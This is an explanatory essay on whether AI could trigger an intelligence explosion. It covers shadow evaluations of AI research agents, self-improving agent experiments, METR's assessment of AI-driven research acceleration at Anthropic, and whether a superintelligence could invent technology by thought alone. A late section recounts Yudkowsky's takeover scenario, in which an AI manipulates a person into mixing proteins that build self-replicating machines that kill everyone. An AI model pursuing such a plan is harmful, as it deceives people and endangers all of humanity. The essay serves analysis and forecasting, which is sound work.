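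Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised what they call shadow evaluations. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and who have spent months on that question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The first two papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data that no longer resembles what it was designed to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and further credits for chips.

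The researchers rejected both resulting papers. The first scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impossible to follow. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then argued that no such signal could work.

The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

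The agents went wrong in how they responded to disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, usually after tests that were too small to show whether the approaches worked. Both agents could request reviews from an AI referee, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

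This evidence is very limited, as there were only five runs: two early trials with Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, the two graded runs, and a repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat failed in similar ways, but ran out of money in just over two days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, their 12 collaborators held a range of views, and their median estimate was only a 30% chance that a paper would earn even a weak acceptance.

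The tested models are also out of date. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team will repeat the evaluations regularly. The team planned to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but does not appear to have published any further runs by early December 2026. Testing Anthropic's best public models may be difficult because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Data Science Dojo reports that Fable 5 handed requests for such research to Opus 4.8, which the team had already tested.

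The newest evidence comes from METR (2026), which tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, mainly because of a strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

It isn't clear how much an AI company needs the skills the agents lacked, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still do most of the work of building better models. But even on Anthropic's account, someone has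 to notice when a line of work has failed, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at that.

### Do the gains compound?

A system can get better for many rounds without getting any better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, express one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X*ₖ is what is being improved, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on it, and *I*ₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. The gains can compound only if *I* improves along with *X*. If a coding agent learns to try every task three times and keep the best answer, it will solve more tasks, but it may be no better at choosing which feature to add next.

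The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment compared the full system, in which improved agents made the modifications, with a version in which the original agent made them all. In that version, later agents could solve tasks but never design their successors. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving and did better on both tests. This suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements, and it is some of the most direct evidence that a self-improvement loop can build on its own gains.

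But this falls well short of an intelligence explosion. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains continued, not that they accelerated, and they don't know whether a longer run would have brought more. The agents formed a branching family tree over the 80 cycles, so there were fewer than 80 generations between the first agent and the best one.

Twice in this line, a new agent also scored below its parent, and only later descendants scored above that parent. In another comparison, the researchers removed the archive and made the system always build on its latest version. The system did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The kind of seed AI Yudkowsky imagined, which repeatedly edits its only copy, would face the same problem unless it could predict which changes would help.

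The wider literature contains little evidence of longer runs. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, usually with people auditing the results. Few systems generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review. Systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better" matter most for an intelligence explosion, but Chen and colleagues found little research on them either. They also cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of method.

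The field is very young, which may partly explain the gap. About three-quarters of the papers in the survey appeared in 2026, and hardly anyone has had time to run a self-improving system for several years. Cost is also an obstacle if every cycle requires training a large new model.

### The "sixty years" claim

El Louadi argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described the idea. The paper adds that every experiment designed to test it has produced modest gains that leveled off after one or two cycles.

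The first statement is still true, since no AI system has set off an intelligence explosion. The second was already wrong when El Louadi wrote it, because the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues had published six months earlier, kept finding better agents long after its second cycle.

The sixty-year span is also misleading, because most of those years contain no serious attempts at self-improvement. Chen and colleagues point out that Good and Schmidhuber proposed their ideas decades before any system could plausibly attempt them. A long series of failed attempts would be good evidence against self-improvement, but the useful record covers only the few years since language models became able to write working code.

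El Louadi supports the claim with two charts, and neither is strong evidence. The first shows AI progress since 2012 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power instead of plotting measured performance. The formula assumes that performance rises smoothly with computing power, so the chart couldn't have shown an acceleration caused by anything other than growth in computing power.

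The second chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. Going from 90% to 93.6%, for example, eliminates more than a third of the remaining errors.

Another part of the argument has held up better. El Louadi observes that even in evolutionary loops, people define the goal, the scoring and the range of possible changes. That was true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and people also set the goal and the scoring in Anthropic's two experiments. Hyperagents is a partial exception because it can edit the method it uses to make changes. The agents in the shadow evaluations had more freedom than most to decide what counted as a good result, but they used that freedom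 badly.

El Louadi's count of zero also covers only public work. Chen and colleagues note that the most advanced self-improvement work happens inside the leading AI companies, and outsiders learn about it only when those companies choose to publish.

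## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at one leading company, Anthropic. METR studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR could publish only part of what it saw. Even if its conclusion is right, a doubled pace is well short of a hard takeoff.

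### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

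Most of the team judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 on "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer or a language model can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

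People were still running the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### How the index works

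The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

share of questions answered correctly = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. If *s* is 0.2, a model 10 points better gets 88% right, and one 20 points better gets 98%. The second ten-point gain barely changes the raw score, but the index counts it as equal to the first. Models that have taken both easy and hard benchmarks tie them to a single scale, so progress remains measurable after everyone has mastered the easy ones.

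On this scale, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, according to the trend LessWrong user dprkay (2026) used to replot METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR's main analysis puts that at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would have been about 15 points a year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis matter more.

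| Data and method | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| The same, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit: a one-time jump, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times |

The second row varies so much because nobody can directly observe how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, recent models have improved less than they seem to have. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model's position then depends on the few questions it still gets wrong. Later in November, METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and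 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it added other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the later rise only corrected for that. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

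Anthropic may instead have made one big leap with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this is possible judging by the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay's compromise, a jump followed by moderately faster progress, also fits the data well and would still mean a real, though smaller, acceleration.

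### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

Companies can train models automatically on tasks that a computer can grade, so models may improve faster on benchmarks than on messy work where a good result is hard to define. The research group Epoch AI likewise warns that the speedup it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. In the laboratory tests, AI agents were much better at engineering than at working out what a disappointing result meant.

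A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect METR's ratio, though. If benchmarks had always made progress look 50% faster than it was, the new pace would still be 1.9 times the old one. The ratio is misleading only if the exaggeration has grown since October 2025, for example because Anthropic started to train more heavily on benchmark-like tasks.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks Anthropic's is the better one to watch because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But coding agents are also where Anthropic has the most reason to concentrate its training, so its index, though perhaps more relevant, may be less representative of AI progress in general than Epoch's.

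### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered, so Anthropic could not use redactions to reverse those conclusions. But outsiders can't check the hidden evidence for mistakes, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

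This weakens some conclusions more than others. Readers can partly check the doubled pace, since the published index gives 1.9 and METR's overall judgment is about 2. They can't check AI's 80% share, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats that finding as one of the central results. The 80% share and the lack of an obvious bottleneck matter most to the case for a runaway loop, but they deserve less confidence than the doubling.

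The timing is a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose product helps to improve itself. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the hidden details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

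The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

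A company can also have reasons to understate the figure. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

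METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, and it acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

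### Code counts and staff estimates

Most other evidence about AI's effect on research comes from counts that are easier to collect but harder to interpret. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026, but that share could reach 100% without the company producing any more code than before.

Output per engineer is a more direct measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, modeled what the increase might mean for research. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR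 disagree with him, and Anthropic's caveat is a reason to doubt the assumption about quality.

Staff estimates cover the whole job, but they depend on how well people can imagine the same work without AI. Anthropic's engineers have put their gain at about fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, where staff voted with emoji, the average was about twelvefold for the most capable internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) found surveys cheap and useful, but warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) had also criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

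Cotra argues that individuals can see a twelvefold gain while their company improves its models only twice as fast.

1. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better software. If each used to contribute half, and growth in training runs stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. If labor and chips for experiments matter equally to software research and only labor increases, tripling research output takes nine times as much labor, because the square root of nine is three.
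3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the required gain keeps rising. Cotra suggests that it may now be about tenfold.

With less demanding inputs, the second step gives fourfold instead of ninefold, and Cotra calls the whole estimate very uncertain. Its agreement with the Slack polls could be a coincidence. If the reasoning is roughly right, though, it is relevant to the dispute over how much chips limit research. In the standard formula with a substitution value of 0.5, even unlimited researchers can only double research output, so AI labor alone could not have tripled software progress. Either chips limit research less than that value implies, or Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments also grew unusually fast, or AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

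### A trial in which AI slowed people down

METR's best-known experiment is a good reason to distrust estimates like these. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

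The tools in that trial are now far out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but judged the results unreliable, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers chose which tasks to submit, and many no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

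METR estimated that AI sped up developers who returned from its first trial by 18% and new recruits by 4%, both with wide margins of error. The true effect was probably larger, because developers left out the tasks where AI helped most. For example, AI might cut half of a developer's tasks from 20 hours to two and make no difference to the rest. If the developer entered only the tasks that AI didn't speed up, even a perfectly run trial would find no benefit.

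The 2025 result doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because those concern much better models more than a year later. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, and a poll can't correct for that error.

### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI speeds up research in general, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in software security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and the researchers audited their work but warned that mistakes probably remained.

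The sharpest change was in security, where each of these cases had more reported flaws in less than eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 |

For cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports showed some sign of AI involvement, but few of Microsoft's did. The new flaws also matter less on average. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. However, attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is discovered.

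Mathematics had sped up somewhat. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to a large online archive of papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now, because in November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists METR used.

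Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic progress. One is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and five AI contributions account for only a small share of that reduction. Another is the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software, with no sign of a change in pace.

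One of the seven records has since fallen sharply. It is the lowest value anyone has proved achievable for the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how the work of multiplying two very large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published a faster method that lowers it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. In November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can go lower, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes. Because the result concerns extremely large grids, it won't necessarily make any training run cheaper.

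METR called it somewhat of a puzzle that progress in algorithms has not visibly sped up. Companies may be discovering better algorithms and keeping them secret, which would fit both the acceleration inside Anthropic and the reason the company gave for its redactions. Secrecy explains less about the public training contest, which outsiders can enter using their own AI tools. But Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public models help with frontier AI development, and people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms. The public record therefore neither confirms METR's estimate for Anthropic nor rules it out.

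### Is progress ahead of AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the research of a leading American company during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the scenario includes dates and numbers, people often compare real progress against it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), several of the scenario's creators calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. One way to get roughly that figure is to take 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end, so the lead could be much larger or disappear.

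The result surprised even them, because three months earlier the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027.

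Naam looks at a different part of the scenario, the length of task that AI can complete on its own, and finds that measured results are far behind. In their own work, OpenAI and Google have measured task lengths of only about 12 and nine minutes, respectively, at an 80% success rate. *AI 2027* implies tasks more than 100 times as long at that success rate. An extrapolation from benchmarks for the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

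Both comparisons can be accurate. A researcher might get a lot done by handing AI hundreds of short tasks, even if it rarely finishes a long one alone. The two sides also use data from different companies, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. But in the scenario, AI goes on to do the research without people. An AI that reliably manages only ten-minute tasks seems far from that, unless its failures on longer tasks have a common cause that developers can soon fix.

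The new forecasts also add little support to METR's estimate, because they depend on it. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest reason for changing their minds. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of the scenario, but he starts from the same assessment.

### A doubled pace or a pace that keeps doubling?

A company that doubles its pace once gets a lasting advantage, but its progress still follows a straight line. In a runaway loop, the pace keeps rising. The table shows progress in years of work at the old pace, with each doubling at the start of a period.

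| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace never changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pace doubles once | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pace doubles every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Pace doubles every three months | 7.5 | 128 | 2,048 |

After one year, the second and third rows are identical. METR's comparison doesn't distinguish them either, because it compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average pace before. It shows at most that the pace has changed, and a hard takeoff would need something more like the last row.

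The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without a runaway loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more training that rewards correct results. People had found a better method, and progress continued at the new speed. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of that one. METR attributes only the second near-doubling, about 18 months after the first, mainly to AI, so the two aren't necessarily the start of a series.

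Cotra argues that even keeping research at double its old pace now requires growing help from AI. If a tool made every researcher ten times as productive and then never improved, progress would jump, but the remaining discoveries would get harder sooner, and the pace would sink back toward its old level. So if the doubled pace holds without faster growth in computing power or hiring, AI must be contributing more each month. Cotra thinks AI could soon contribute enough to raise the pace again, and naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

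That extrapolation requires a strong enough feedback loop, which Naam disputes on the basis of the feedback calculation. It also requires data on how AI's contribution has changed over time, and very little is public. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. If the speedup kept growing by the same ratio every six months, it would double about once a year. But if the May figure were 1.5, which is well within the uncertainty, doubling would take almost three years.

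## Could a superintelligence invent world-changing technology by thought alone?

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is in AI research, which happens mostly inside computers. To remake the physical world, a superintelligence would also have to turn an idea into a first working device. It could probably invent some things by thought alone, such as proofs and programs. A new machine or medicine would almost certainly need experiments, though perhaps far fewer than people would need.

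### How far can thinking replace testing?

People who expect a hard takeoff point out that human researchers waste a lot of evidence. A superintelligence could read every published result, notice patterns in old data that people missed, and invent faster ways to simulate experiments. It could also choose designs whose behavior is easy to predict, even when less predictable designs would be better. If the data left several possibilities open, it could look for a design that works under all of them.

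In an online debate about molecular machines, one participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories, a fixed amount of computing power and practically no experiments. The participant guessed that this group would have a 40% chance of designing working molecular machines, and added that a superintelligence might be more capable still. Nobody can test that guess, but it explains why many people don't treat slow human progress as evidence about a superintelligence.

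Greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed to find a working design. Suppose a million designs look equally promising and only one works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining designs, 20 experiments are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Even a superintelligence couldn't reliably find the working design with fewer than 20 yes-or-no results, unless existing data already ruled out some of the designs. Experiments with more detailed results would reduce the number further.

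If each of those 20 experiments depends on the one before, they take 20 weeks at a week each, or five years at three months each. The case for invention by thought alone is therefore that existing data already contain most of the answer and computation can supply the rest.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Computation can't always predict what a physical system will do, even when the rules are simple. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are fairly good for a few days but after about ten days are worse than a guess based on the local climate.

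A simplified pinball table shows how quickly this can happen. Three round bumpers, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and has no friction, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. The ball hits the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*.
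2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next bumper, it is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which is five times *d*.

After *n* bounces, the error is at least 5^*n* times its starting size. An error of 10^−10 meters, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out much better predictions, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

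Extra precision helps little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, the ball's path is predictable for four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate adds only eight more.

Critics of this argument reply that a good pinball player doesn't need to predict the ball's whole path. The player catches the ball on a flipper, sends it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keeps it away from the bumpers. Feedback can control the ball even among the bumpers. If a machine measured the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter and nudged it back on course after each bounce, the error would reach only about half a millimeter before the next correction. Engineers use this kind of fast feedback to control the hot, turbulent plasma in fusion experiments.

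Some useful predictions are still possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next April, but it is easy to estimate how many rainy days April usually has. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even statistics like this change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely.

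The ability to steer chaotic systems is a good reason to doubt that chaos would make a superintelligence weak. But steering requires sensors and controls that are already in place, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence could invent technology by thought alone. An inventor can often avoid chaos, though, by choosing stiff, regular structures that behave predictably. Chaos is therefore a much smaller obstacle to designing a machine than to making long-range forecasts, which it seriously limits.

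### When there are too many possibilities

Other problems can be solved in principle but would take too much computation. A driver planning a round trip through 60 towns has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check them all, and no known method finds the shortest route quickly for every map. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

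But the driver doesn't need the shortest route. For ordinary distances, fast methods can guarantee one at most 50% longer, and they usually do much better. Predicting how a protein folds also looks hopeless in general, and critics used to cite it as an obstacle to Yudkowsky's scenarios, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately. The general difficulty of a problem is therefore weak evidence about the cases that matter in practice. AlphaFold still depended on experiments, though, because it learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

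More computation can't supply a missing fact. A computational physicist who writes as titotal gives the example of a person whose password is the name of their first cat, which was named by a stranger. A superintelligence could list likely cat names, but it couldn't deduce the right one from the owner's conversation. Similarly, the exact properties of a piece of silicon depend on its impurities, which someone has to measure.

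### Why chemists still need laboratories

Replacing experiments with calculation is difficult in chemistry, even though physicists have known the basic equation for a century. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, and so, in principle, how a material or a drug molecule behaves. But electrons affect one another, so a computer has to consider every combination of their positions.

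Suppose a computer represents space as a very coarse grid, with 10 points in each of three directions. One electron then has 10^3 possible positions, and *N* electrons have 10^(3*N*) combinations of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom of table salt have 28 electrons in total. Just describing them, before solving the equation, takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

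Researchers therefore use easier equations that approximate how electrons affect one another. In 2023, titotal compared a fast method called LDA with a more accurate one called GW, assuming that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method, GW, makes significant errors. Both methods are commonly tested on the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a crystal can't have, which determines the color of an LED, among other things. LDA's predictions are often off by a factor of two or more. GW's were off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Researchers typically use rough calculations to narrow thousands of candidate materials down to a few, which they then make and measure.

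These are limits of known methods, and a superintelligence might find better ones. Large quantum computers could also handle some of these calculations efficiently. Critics of titotal rightly objected that human failure to find a shortcut doesn't rule one out, but nobody has shown that a good enough one exists. An inventor who used a new approximation on an unfamiliar structure would still need to check it, usually by experiment.

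### Drexler's molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology is the best-known example of something a superintelligence might invent. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift around in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, which would use tiny machines to bring reactive molecules together at exactly the right place. He later described a desktop "nanofactory" that would join the resulting parts into larger objects, including more nanofactories.

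*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists some of Drexler's estimates, all of which came from calculations. The machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and together they would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

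Experts who reviewed Drexler's calculations couldn't determine whether his proposal would work. GiveWell reports that the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in the calculations. However, the Academy thought that the speed, error rates and range of products of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea, but in a report mostly about other kinds of nanotechnology. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the proposal was possible even in principle.

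### Drexler against Smalley

The most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler.

Smalley argued that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that there isn't room for enough tiny fingers to hold them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the fingers and couldn't be released. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would instead position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells.

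Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that machines could use conveyors and positioners in place of water and random motion. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the molecules or their positions, or try to make something else. Smalley thought only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

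Drexler wrote to the same magazine in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water, according to *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. None of the people GiveWell interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible, and hardly anyone had tried the reactions the two men were arguing about.

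### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky later described a more alarming version of his custom-protein scenario. An AI orders the proteins online and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines that live on sunlight and air. These machines spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, meaning that a real one might find a better method.

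In 2023, titotal investigated how much of this anyone had achieved. The phrase came from Yudkowsky, not from any scientific field. The closest research was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had started in the early 2000s. They hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications the project listed were theoretical or computational.

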